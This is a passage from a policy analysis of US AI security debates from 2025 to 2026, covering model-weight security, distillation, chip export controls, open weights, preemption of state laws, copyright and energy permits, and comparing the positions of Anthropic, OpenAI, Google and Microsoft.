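The White House offered the most help with information. In the text reproduced by AGORA, officials told the intelligence agencies and several departments to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. They also told the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading American developers on protection against hackers and insiders. Homeland Security was to set up an information-sharing centre for AI threats, much like those Anthropic had mentioned. The centre was mainly meant to help critical infrastructure as a whole, so a power company might benefit as much as a lab.

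The plan also called for new technical standards for high-security data centres, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This is close to RAND's level 5. But the standards covered only data centres for military and intelligence use, while Anthropic had asked for standards for training and inference clusters in general. This matters because a lab usually trains its models and serves its commercial customers elsewhere, and a thief can go after the worst-protected copy. The labs could adopt the government's standards at their other sites, but the plan did not require it.

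None of these provisions speeds up clearances, sets standards for confidential computing or orders the study of highly agentic models. Anthropic does not seem to have minded much. In its response to the plan, it praised the work on security coordination and did not mention the requests the plan had left out.

The plan set no deadlines for the security work. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) prepared a hearing on how the administration was carrying out the plan, and asked what might get in the way. After the Mythos disclosure in April, Rosen and Covino urged the White House to speed up the standards for high-security data centres and to try out a small, highly secure installation for running models. They also wanted the National Security Agency (NSA) to offer the labs and their data centres the voluntary help with detecting threats that it already gave other companies. Their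 requests suggest that the standards were still unfinished nine months after the plan, and that the labs did not yet routinely get such help from the NSA.

Officials made clearer progress on testing. By August 2026 they had finished a voluntary framework for testing how well models can carry out cyberattacks, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. Such tests help officials decide which models most need protection, but they don't make the models harder to steal. In November, Commerce removed the export control on closed weights from the regulations, though Anthropic had wanted it tightened.

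### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer does not need access to the rival's weights, so even a level 5 data centre would not prevent this. To prevent it, a lab has to recognise suspicious customers among its ordinary ones.

Distillation also damages the export controls differently, because a distiller still needs its own chips for training and gets an imitation that may be worse than the original. But it needs only user accounts, not spies or stolen passwords.

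American law is poorly suited to dealing with distillation. Jones (2026), who works on policy at Failure-First AI Research, contrasts it with the case of Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of stealing confidential chip design documents from Google. Trade-secret law normally deals with insiders who take documents, as Ding did, whereas a distiller only observes how a model behaves. Jones thinks a trade-secret claim might work if the outputs revealed the weights or the model's design, but nobody had tested this in court. A copyright claim looks even weaker, because a model's answers probably have no human author and therefore no copyright.

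OpenAI's position on copyright may make that route even harder. Lehane argued in 2025 that its models learn patterns from other people's works and do not copy them, and a distiller could defend learning from ChatGPT in the same way.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), a set of proposals for governments published in June, treats distillation as an attack that developers should monitor. It recommends channels for developers to report attacks and countermeasures to a government agency and to each other. Sharing between rivals is sensible because a distiller blocked by one lab can go to another. The security proposals include no punishment for distillers, but in the case that worries Washington most, the distiller would be in China and would likely be hard to punish.

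### A duty to report stolen weights

The same framework goes well beyond what Anthropic had asked for in 2025. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to maintain a security programme against outsiders and insiders, describe it publicly in general terms, and give the agency the details on request. They would also have to run regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them.

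If someone took a model's weights or maliciously altered them, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering the incident or having good reason to believe it had happened. Fines for failing to comply would grow with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue. But labs can only report thefts they notice, and a good intelligence service will try to copy the weights undetected. Fifteen days is also a long time if the stolen model is good at hacking, though the reports would be more accurate than if labs had to file them within hours.

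Anthropic was less strict about the security itself. The framework requires the security programme to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but sets no minimum such as RAND's level 4. It lists fines for skipping evaluations, failing to publish a safety framework and failing to report incidents, but none specifically for poor security. An agency could therefore punish a lab more easily for failing to report a theft than for the poor security that allowed it.

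The framework also covers another weak point, which the April incident with the contractor had exposed. It would require outside testers and partners with special access to a model to protect it to a degree that matches the sensitivity of their access.

### Where security brings secrecy

Confidential computing, guards and penetration tests protect a lab without limiting what its researchers can publish, and the only new things the lab has to keep secret are the weaknesses the tests find.

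Receiving classified intelligence causes more difficulty inside the company. Suppose an agency warns a cleared security officer at a lab that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers. The officer can restrict the engineer's access, but may not be free to tell colleagues why. Most of the lab's foreign employees could never get a clearance to hear the explanation. The labs asked for this arrangement. It applies to the government's secrets, so accepting it doesn't commit the labs to government control over their own secrets.

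Under Anthropic's proposal, reports of stolen weights would go to federal agencies and national laboratories and be exempt from public-records laws. Developers could black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or national security, as long as they marked the cuts. Independent evaluators would see the full versions and could say publicly whether the cuts were reasonable, but could not reveal what had been removed. There are good reasons to keep a break-in secret until the lab has fixed the vulnerability, but customers and the public might never learn of a theft that the government had known about for years.

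Security for research methods comes closest to military secrecy. Twenty experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 considered human intelligence the most serious threat, including employees who let something slip in conversation or in a conference talk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that protecting methods at level 4 or 5 could require isolated buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping, vetting to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and who they communicate with. Labs might not be able to do all of this without the government, but none asked for anything like it in 2025.

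A lab does not have to protect everything equally, though. The same RAND report gives the example of an organisation that aims for level 4 security for its weights but stays at level 2 for its methods. Its researchers could keep going to conferences while much stronger defences protected the models, but a determined foreign service could probably still find out how the organisation had built them.

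## Why do the companies disagree about export controls?

The companies mostly agreed about selling chips to China itself. In March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both suggested widening the controls, and Google and Microsoft supported the aim of keeping advanced AI technology away from hostile states. They disagreed mostly about the diffusion rule, which also rationed chips for countries such as Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates. Chips sold to these countries might end up in China, but if the countries could not get enough American chips, they might buy Chinese ones.

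### What each company asked for

When Meyer compared the positions of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft for Fortune, only Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the middle tier. Anthropic also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the existing controls. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at initially training a model, but very good at generating text. Generating text is also part of training, because developers improve reasoning models by having them write huge numbers of answers and reinforcing the good ones.

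Anthropic proposed agreements between governments for countries with a high risk of smuggling. Before such a country could host data centres with more than 50,000 chips from American companies, it would have to align its export controls with the American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The diffusion rule already let countries raise their caps by signing agreements, so Anthropic was mostly asking the new administration to keep and extend that part. It also wanted the government to lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s below which an order needed no licence, and to give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money for enforcement.

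OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers but move most countries into the top one. Lehane treated the whole world except China and its few allies as a potential market. Any country could join the top tier if it committed to using AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms and was unlikely to let American chips leak to others. The middle tier would contain only countries that had failed to stop such leaks in the past. Data centres in those countries could still buy advanced chips if they met the top tier's security requirements and added further safeguards, such as features built into the chips to prevent diversion.

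Lehane also wanted to drop the national caps on computing power for countries in the top tier. Since the closest allies already had no caps, this would mainly have helped the countries that moved up into that tier. He was much stricter about China. He wanted America to coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips, and suggested extending the controls on China to chips used for running models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning. He did not name the H20, but it fits that description.

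Google complained that the diffusion rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It gave no examples and promised a fuller analysis by the rule's deadline in May. The text of the regulation, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, contains one likely example. Every cloud company with blanket permission to build abroad could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and its closest allies, but only American companies also had to keep half at home. Google did not object to enforcement, and wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to have enough resources, use AI to catch smugglers and process licences faster.

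At the end of February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a blog post titled *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*. Smith wanted to abolish the caps and stop treating friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, Singapore, Indonesia, Israel and the UAE as second-tier. But he wanted to keep the requirement to put chips in secure, certified data centres, and to give the Commerce Department the resources to enforce it. According to Meyer, Microsoft was worried about small data-centre companies in Asia and the Middle East that rented out chips without asking many questions about the customer.

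### Thirty orders of 1,700 chips

Anthropic put the price of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. Thirty such orders would bring 51,000 chips into middle-tier countries for $1.2 billion, without review and without counting towards the national caps. That is slightly more chips than the standard cap allows for one of these countries.

It is also about as many chips as DeepSeek reportedly had when it released R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the number at about 50,000 in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, relying on the research firm SemiAnalysis. About 10,000 of those were H100s and the rest were versions that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, so the chips from the thirty orders would be better overall than DeepSeek's.

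A limit on the size of each order does not limit the total, because a smuggler with enough money could split a large purchase among front companies and keep every order below 1,700.

But it does not show that anyone did this, or what share of the chips would have reached China. Many orders of this size would come from ordinary businesses and universities. The exemption also can't explain how DeepSeek got its chips, because the diffusion rule came out in the same month that DeepSeek released R1.

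Lowering the limit to 500 chips would help somewhat, because the smuggler would need 102 orders instead of 30 and would have more chances to get caught. Officials would also have to review many more harmless orders, so the change would work much better with the extra enforcement money that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic did not propose a specific limit, and suggested that a government committee choose one after weighing the risk of smuggling against the burden on legitimate trade.

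Amodei thought the controls could stop China from getting a million chips, but he did not expect them to stop purchases of a few tens of thousands, which are much easier to hide. At Anthropic's price, a million H100s would cost more than $23 billion and take almost 600 orders of 1,700 chips each.

### Keeping chips from China or winning other markets

Amodei's main argument for denying chips to China is that better models require more chips, and China cannot make enough good ones. He wanted the resulting lead partly for safety. He told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were level, neither would be able to slow down, whereas a country two years ahead could use six months of its lead to make its models safe. America could also get further ahead by developing AI faster, but that would leave it less time to be careful. Holding China back would avoid some of this trade-off.

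Smith was more worried about losing customers. A company planning to build on American technology needs to know that it can buy more computing power in a few years, so a cap can drive it away long before its country reaches the cap. Smith predicted that such customers would turn to China, and compared this to China's rapid rise in 5G mobile networks. Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025) quotes him as saying that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries that they "can't rely on the US". He also argued that Microsoft needed exports to keep investing at its current rate, including in the US.

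In most of the world, America can win customers for its AI without supplying China. The Biden White House, which designed the caps, wanted the world's AI to run on "American rails", and Lehane used the same phrase to argue for wider exports. The two aims conflict when a sale to a foreign customer might also supply China.

Nvidia applied the market argument to China itself. Jordan Schneider, who was interviewing Amodei, described Nvidia's view as being that the fewer chips America sells to China, the more customers Huawei will have. Amodei replied that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but too late to matter. He expected the decisive period to be 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. He thought Chinese factories would struggle to make competitive chips until then, partly because America also restricted sales and repairs of chipmaking machines.

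Amodei and Nvidia disagree largely about when AI will have its main effects. If very powerful AI arrives by 2030 and gives whoever has it a lasting advantage, a few years of chip scarcity in China could be worth a stronger Huawei later. If the effects come gradually over decades, Nvidia's argument looks much better, because America would have given up a large market and encouraged a competitor for a temporary benefit.

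There is decent evidence that China could not easily replace American chips. In July 2025 Anthropic cited testimony by Commerce Department leaders and wrote that Huawei still had trouble producing enough chips, although its best chips had more raw computing power than the H20. No Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read data from its memory and limits how fast it can run a model. Anthropic also expected the Communist Party to pursue self-sufficiency in chips whether or not America sold the H20. If that is right, selling China American chips would do little to hold Huawei back.

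It is less clear that the controls have kept China short of chips. After the first controls in 2022, Nvidia made the H800, which was legal to sell to China because it had slower connections between chips. Amodei said developers soon found ways to train models despite them, and the US government banned the H800 in 2023.

Smuggling may have been a larger problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If each chip needs one to two kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips. Amodei had thought the controls could prevent purchases on that scale. The estimate suggests that the controls have not kept chips out, but also that Chinese companies still strongly preferred Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

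The evidence that caps would push other countries towards Huawei is weaker. Smith described worried customers, but he did not name any country that had switched or give a figure for lost sales. Nobody could test his prediction because the government never enforced the caps.

### US chip policy since May 2025

When the Commerce Department abandoned the diffusion rule in May 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security gave reasons much like Smith's. It argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. On the same day, it announced guidance on the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend series. The guidance was a step towards the coordinated global ban OpenAI wanted, but fell well short of it.

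National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that dropping the rule left no American export control on renting computing power through the cloud. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had said that restricting rentals to Chinese companies was less urgent than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at once, while a chip that has reached China can train one model after another. But he thought the government would eventually have to stop such rentals, at least on a large scale.

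The government imposed export controls on the H20 chip in the spring of 2025, as Anthropic wanted, but by July it had decided to allow sales again. Anthropic objected to the reversal in its response to the Action Plan.

In January 2026 the government went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covered Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and anything less advanced. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Now they would decide case by case, if the exporter certified among other things that:

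- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments of the product to China would be at most half of the shipments to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips before export;
- the buyer would screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The limit of one half still allows large sales. If Nvidia shipped a million of these chips to American customers, it could apply to sell up to 500,000 to China, about ten times as many as DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Officials defended the change by saying it would secure the "national security benefits" of American leadership in AI, so the government was now using national security to justify selling more chips to China.

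The new policy applied only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. Officials would still, by default, refuse licences for shipments to a Chinese company's branch in another country. So a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

Amodei still opposed such sales six months later. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, he wrote that America should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling and other workarounds. He called this the most direct way to keep authoritarian governments from building more powerful models than America's.

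Meanwhile, the unenforced diffusion rule had confused some exporters. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The diffusion rule moved part of this requirement into a section that the bureau later promised not to enforce, and some exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to get high-end chips. On 31 May 2026 the bureau said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along, but it let legitimate data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had.

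In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) let the UAE's government and approved companies there obtain advanced chips without a licence. Smith had complained that the UAE, among other countries, was placed in the second tier. Lehane proposed reserving the top tier for countries that use AI to promote their citizens' freedoms, and the UAE, an absolute monarchy, would have been hard to classify under that rule. An official could have reached different conclusions depending on whether they judged the country by its promises about AI, its treatment of its citizens or its record on smuggling.

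The government closed the rental gap in November. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers would need a licence for any data centre above 12 million units of total processing performance that serves companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each, which is less than half the number Anthropic considered too high in 2025. The rule counts aggregate computing power, so splitting a purchase into small orders should be less useful. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

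Exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials thought chips were especially likely to be diverted. But companies based in the United States did not need this licence if they filed monthly reports.

The rule came days after a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), members of Congress were also looking into whether officials had mishandled an investigation of diverted chips. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule for the bureau.

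The result matches part of each company's 2025 position. The limits on renting and smuggling are close to what Anthropic wanted. The government singled out the five countries for their risk of diversion, which was OpenAI's Lehane's test for the middle tier. The exemption for American companies largely meets Google's complaint about cloud providers. It also benefits Microsoft, although Singapore and Indonesia were on Smith's list of friends that deserved better treatment.

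By early December, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that had been delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The firm thought Chinese labs might train their models at home and run them abroad. If so, the rule would increase demand for chips inside China, where Huawei sells its own and American companies could still apply to sell the H200. The five countries may also test Smith's prediction better than the diffusion rule did, if buyers there have to choose between waiting for an American licence and ordering from Huawei.

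### Model weights and open models

Anthropic asked in 2025 for export restrictions on "certain model weights", and Lehane wrote of controls on weights "if any". The Bureau of Industry and Security had limited the diffusion rule's control on weights to certain advanced closed models.

A thief would ignore the licence requirement, so the control could help against theft only by keeping weights out of places where they were easier to steal. Lehane wanted to do much the same through security rules for foreign data centres. He worried that strict controls on weights would slow the spread of American models and leave room for Chinese ones. Anthropic did not say which models it wanted to restrict, so it is hard to tell how much its proposal would have cost American exporters. The question mattered less after the government dropped the control in November 2026.

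The companies also argued about open weights. In July 2026 there were reports that American officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its sales. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a "public good".

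Amodei argued that a ban would not address either of the dangers he cared about most. An authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army and police, whatever models American businesses used. Terrorists and criminals could still download open models, because the ban would apply only to legitimate American companies. He did think open models could be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor their use or withdraw them. Instead of a ban, he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, along with chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

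He agreed with much of the letter, including that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. But he disagreed that broad access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it could take years. This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because the balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields, and a general principle about openness can't settle which side benefits more in each.

 

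Opposing a ban on all open models is compatible with blocking particular ones. If a government required tests before release and a model failed, its developer might have to keep the weights private. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei had already said he did not want China to get a very powerful American model, whether through theft or through release by its developer. The Next Web reported that by July 2026 OpenAI also favoured tighter controls on the most capable systems.

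Testing would do little about a Chinese developer that refused to take part, since anyone in the world could download its model. Amodei accepted that the tests would have to be global, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons risks out of self-interest. If it did not, chip controls would be the main remaining way to slow the training of dangerous models where American law does not apply.

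## How was national security used to argue for relief from regulation?

OpenAI opened its March 2025 proposals with federal preemption of state AI laws, ahead of export controls, copyright and energy. It argued that state laws could cause America to lose its lead over China, and it made much the same argument about copyright. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cited national security when they asked for faster construction of power plants.

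### The exchange OpenAI proposed

The voluntary tests that Lehane wanted were part of a broader exchange. AI companies would share with the federal government what they learned about their models and give it access where appropriate. In return, they would get relief from state laws.

The companies would deal with the government through a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps a redesigned AI Safety Institute, drawing on experts from all the national-security and economic agencies. This office would offer testing on secure federal premises, compare American AI with that of rivals, and check foreign models for back doors. Participating companies would get liability protection, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security.

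Only participants would get this protection, so labs would have a strong reason to join. But Lehane set no minimum for what they had to share, and did not say whether a company could lose its protection by sharing very little. The White House could create the front door by itself, but preemption, the main benefit, would need an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote.

The 781 state AI bills that Lehane complained about covered far more than the rules he wanted to preempt, and most bills fail. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, later counted 1,134 state AI bills in all of 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lehane's only example of a state rule on frontier model security was California's SB 1047. That bill would have made developers of large models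 liable for some harms, but the governor had already vetoed it.

The full argument has four steps:

1. State laws slow American AI companies.
2. Chinese companies escape these laws.
3. America's lead is narrow, so even a modest delay could lose it.
4. Losing the lead would endanger the country, so Congress should override the state laws.

### Do state laws slow American labs?

By the end of 2025, two states had enacted laws on frontier models, so the argument for relief from regulation is easier to judge than it was in March. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that both apply their strictest requirements only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

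A critic of the RAISE Act at the think tank AEI asked leading language models to read it and estimate how much work compliance would take. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or roughly one full-time employee. The method is crude, but the estimates would have to be far too low for the cost to matter much. Even if a company paid lawyers $1,000 an hour for all of the work, 2,810 hours would cost $2.8 million, less than 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the strictest rules.

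Besides adding hours of paperwork, the two laws might lead a lab to delay a release until its lawyers are satisfied, or to drop a research project that could create legal trouble. But they mostly require things that the large labs already did under their voluntary safety policies. Legislators also softened SB 53 before it passed. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement to publish risk assessments of models that a company uses only internally.

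Much larger cost estimates exist, but they concern other kinds of laws. The same trade group estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that depended on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated the cost of imposing comprehensive rules nationwide, using Colorado's 2024 law as its example, according to the Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw. That law regulated "high-risk" AI systems and applied to the businesses that used them as well as to developers. When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed it, he warned that a patchwork of such rules could "hamper innovation and deter competition", Government Technology reported. These may be good reasons to oppose Colorado's law, but slower adoption by ordinary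 businesses has at most an indirect effect on which country builds the best models.

The laws on frontier models are also less of a patchwork than the companies feared. The RAISE Act copies much of its text from SB 53, and New York's governor negotiated late amendments that brought the two closer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days but requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can comply with both laws by always meeting the shorter deadline. Bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts follow a similar model, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found. State laws could still diverge over time, especially if each state amends its own after a different scandal.

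Supporters of preemption often say that differing state rules hurt start-ups most. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) conceded that large companies find these rules "a manageable cost of doing business", but called them an insurmountable barrier for small ones. This could be true of laws like Colorado's, but it is a weak objection to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because very few start-ups train models with 10^26 operations.

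### Do Chinese companies escape them?

On paper, SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply only to American companies. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and the definition depends on computing power, not nationality. The RAISE Act applies to frontier developers who make their models available in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A Chinese company that offered a large enough model to New Yorkers would have to comply.

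Lehane claimed only that the laws were easier to enforce against American companies, and he was probably right. California can fine a company with offices in San Francisco, but it would struggle to collect from a company in Hangzhou that has no American property and posts its model weights online.

A federal law would also be hard to enforce abroad. The federal government could do more than California, for instance by banning a company's app, but it can't inspect a laboratory in China either. If this difficulty were a good reason to drop a rule, it would count against nearly every American rule on AI, including the federal ones that OpenAI began to propose in 2026.

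Chinese companies are also regulated, so avoiding California's law is less of an advantage than it sounds. The opinion piece in Fortune admits that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation" and argues only that it is the same everywhere in China.

### How much does a narrow lead matter?

If China is about seven to eight months behind, as Rosen and Covino estimate, America's lead really is narrow. The argument then depends on how long a law would delay new models. Delaying every new model by a week would use up about 3 percent of that lead, and delaying them by three months would use up more than a third. SB 53 and the RAISE Act look much closer to the one-week delay. SB 1047 might have caused longer delays, because a lab that fears lawsuits has a reason to keep testing.

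The fourth step also leaves out the security benefits the laws might have. A lab that has to plan for catastrophic misuse may become better at preventing it, and early incident reports would help officials respond. A law that reduces the risk of a biological attack but shortens the lead over China by a few days could easily make the country safer overall.

The argument that defence is a federal job is better because it does not depend on delays. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, made a version of it in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). He added that California, where most of the leading labs are based, could effectively set policy for the whole country. Both points are reasonable, because state officials normally can't see the classified intelligence that would show them which dangers are real, and voters in other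 states have no say in who runs California.

However, this argument supports federal rules, whereas in 2025 OpenAI wanted preemption with a purely voluntary programme. Roberts thought Congress could either write standards for frontier models or just stop the states from doing so. The second option would stop the states from regulating without using the federal government's greater expertise. OpenAI later moved towards the first option. In its June 2026 blueprint, it proposed writing recent state laws into federal law before preempting the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

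### Google and Anthropic

Google also wanted Congress to preempt state laws that affect frontier models, which it called "properly a federal prerogative". Unlike OpenAI, it did not present preemption as part of an exchange. It asked for a unified national framework focused on protecting national security that would still let American companies innovate, and it wanted one national approach to privacy for similar reasons.

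Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in an AI system's life should be liable for that step. It said that developers often can't see how business customers use their models, and that they should not be liable for misuse by customers or end users. Developers would have to provide information, such as how they trained the model and how people can oversee it.

This works well for ordinary products. If a bank uses a general-purpose model to reject loan applications unfairly, the bank is better placed than Google to notice. It works less well for the dangers that make AI a national-security issue. A lawsuit won't deter someone who uses a model to build a biological weapon, and that person probably can't pay damages. The developer decides how well the model refuses such requests, so Google's principle of control seems to make the developer responsible for at least that step.

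Anthropic did not join the push for preemption. In its submission, it did not ask for relief from state AI laws or help with copyright. The only state and local burdens it wanted to reduce were permits for power plants and data centres. Later in 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53, and the Assembly's analysis lists no other frontier developer as a supporter.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, suggested that Anthropic wanted regulation out of self-interest, because companies with large legal departments can cope with complicated state laws while start-ups with little capital can't. SB 53 doesn't fit this explanation well, since its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. In any case, Anthropic took the threat from China at least as seriously as OpenAI did but saw no need to override state laws, so a company can accept most of the security argument without accepting OpenAI's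 remedy.

### Copyright

American fair use law allows some uses of copyrighted works without the owner's permission. In March 2025, it was unsettled whether this covered training AI models. Lehane argued that it did, but he also listed the United States among the democracies that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute", and he wanted the government to weigh in on the ongoing lawsuits.

Lehane expected Chinese developers to ignore copyright. If American companies were left without fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

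The claim about China is plausible, though Lehane gave no evidence for it. The weak point is the assumption that American companies would lose access to the works if they lost fair use. They could still buy licences, which was the Hollywood group's main reply. Google, however, said that negotiations with rights holders are often "highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy". Both sides have a point, because a lab can negotiate with a large publisher or film studio, but not with everyone who has written a blog post. Without fair use, American models would probably have less data and cost more to train, but they would still have a lot of data.

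Data alone is also unlikely to decide the race. In the same submission, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had shown how to make models more intelligent by giving them more computing power while they work on a task, and America was far ahead in chips. The race would be over only if losing some data outweighed that advantage. Lehane did not estimate how much worse a model would be without the works in question.

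Even if access to all these works were essential to national security, it would not have to be free. Congress could let labs train on anything and require them to pay authors at a fixed rate. Armies need steel and fuel, and governments still pay the companies that supply them. The security argument can at most show that the labs should have access. It doesn't settle who should pay, which is what most of the dispute between the labs and the rights holders is about.

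Lehane's requests were much milder than his warning. He wanted the government to:

- stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American AI companies;
- keep track of how much data American companies can get;
- release more of its own data;
- follow debates and lawsuits at home and intervene where important principles were at stake.

None of these would have changed American copyright law. He thought government data would be particularly important if new copyright rules restricted what companies could train on, so he apparently expected the race to continue under such rules.

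Google asked for much the same freedom but did not base its request on national security. It wrote that fair use, and similar exceptions for text and data mining, had made scientific and social advances possible without significantly affecting rights holders. As an example, it said a model could search scientific papers for new hypotheses. It also wanted privacy laws to exempt publicly available information. Google's argument is easier to defend because it does not depend on a forecast about China, although many rights holders would dispute that the effect on them is small.

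### Electricity and public money

Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. It asked the government to set a target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by that year, to be met through faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines, the use of federal land and perhaps some existing federal funds. This was very ambitious, given that the United States added 51 gigawatts of capacity for all purposes in 2024, a figure from a later OpenAI letter.

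Anthropic's security argument was that labs short of power might move abroad, which is why the location of power plants matters as well as their number. But the export restrictions on model weights that Anthropic also wanted could keep the models at home too. With both measures in place, a power shortage would delay the labs instead of driving them abroad.

Lehane's March submission suggested a "national security waiver" from the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. He also supported tax credits, loans and government guarantees. And he wanted officials to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put urgent orders first, to prioritise turbines and transformers for data centres.

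On 27 October 2025 he followed this up with a letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. OpenAI (2025) warned of an "electron gap", saying that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, more than eight times as much as the United States. It asked for a national target of adding 100 gigawatts a year.

The gap is real, but the comparison is weak evidence about AI. Capacity is the most a power plant can produce, not what it produces over a year, and most of China's new plants will supply factories and homes. The target also far exceeded the needs of OpenAI, whose Stargate project had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity and was to reach ten. OpenAI explained that 100 gigawatts would also cover ordinary demand and replace old plants. In effect, it was using the race with China to argue for a new national energy policy, which may be a good idea but needs other arguments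 too.

The letter also asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and electrical equipment, and asked the government to offer manufacturers grants, loans and guarantees. The case for helping equipment makers is fairly strong. OpenAI reported that companies often had to wait more than two years for critical parts, and more factories would shorten the wait. The case for a tax credit on data centres is weaker, because Lehane had written in March that hundreds of billions of dollars were "waiting to be invested" in AI infrastructure. If money was not the problem, the credit would mostly have paid companies to build what investors already wanted to finance.

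The security argument is stronger for permits than for preemption, because the delays are much longer. Lehane wrote that transmission lines can take ten years or more, and according to the October letter, one in the Midwest took 13. A lab can hire someone to write the reports that New York requires, but it can't train a model without electricity. Faster permits have a downside too, largely for people who live near the new plants, who lose some of their chance to object.

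The companies also made more progress with this request. One of the executive orders Trump issued with the Action Plan dealt with permits for data centres, and by October the Energy Department had recommended standard rules for connecting very large customers to the grid.

### What happened to preemption

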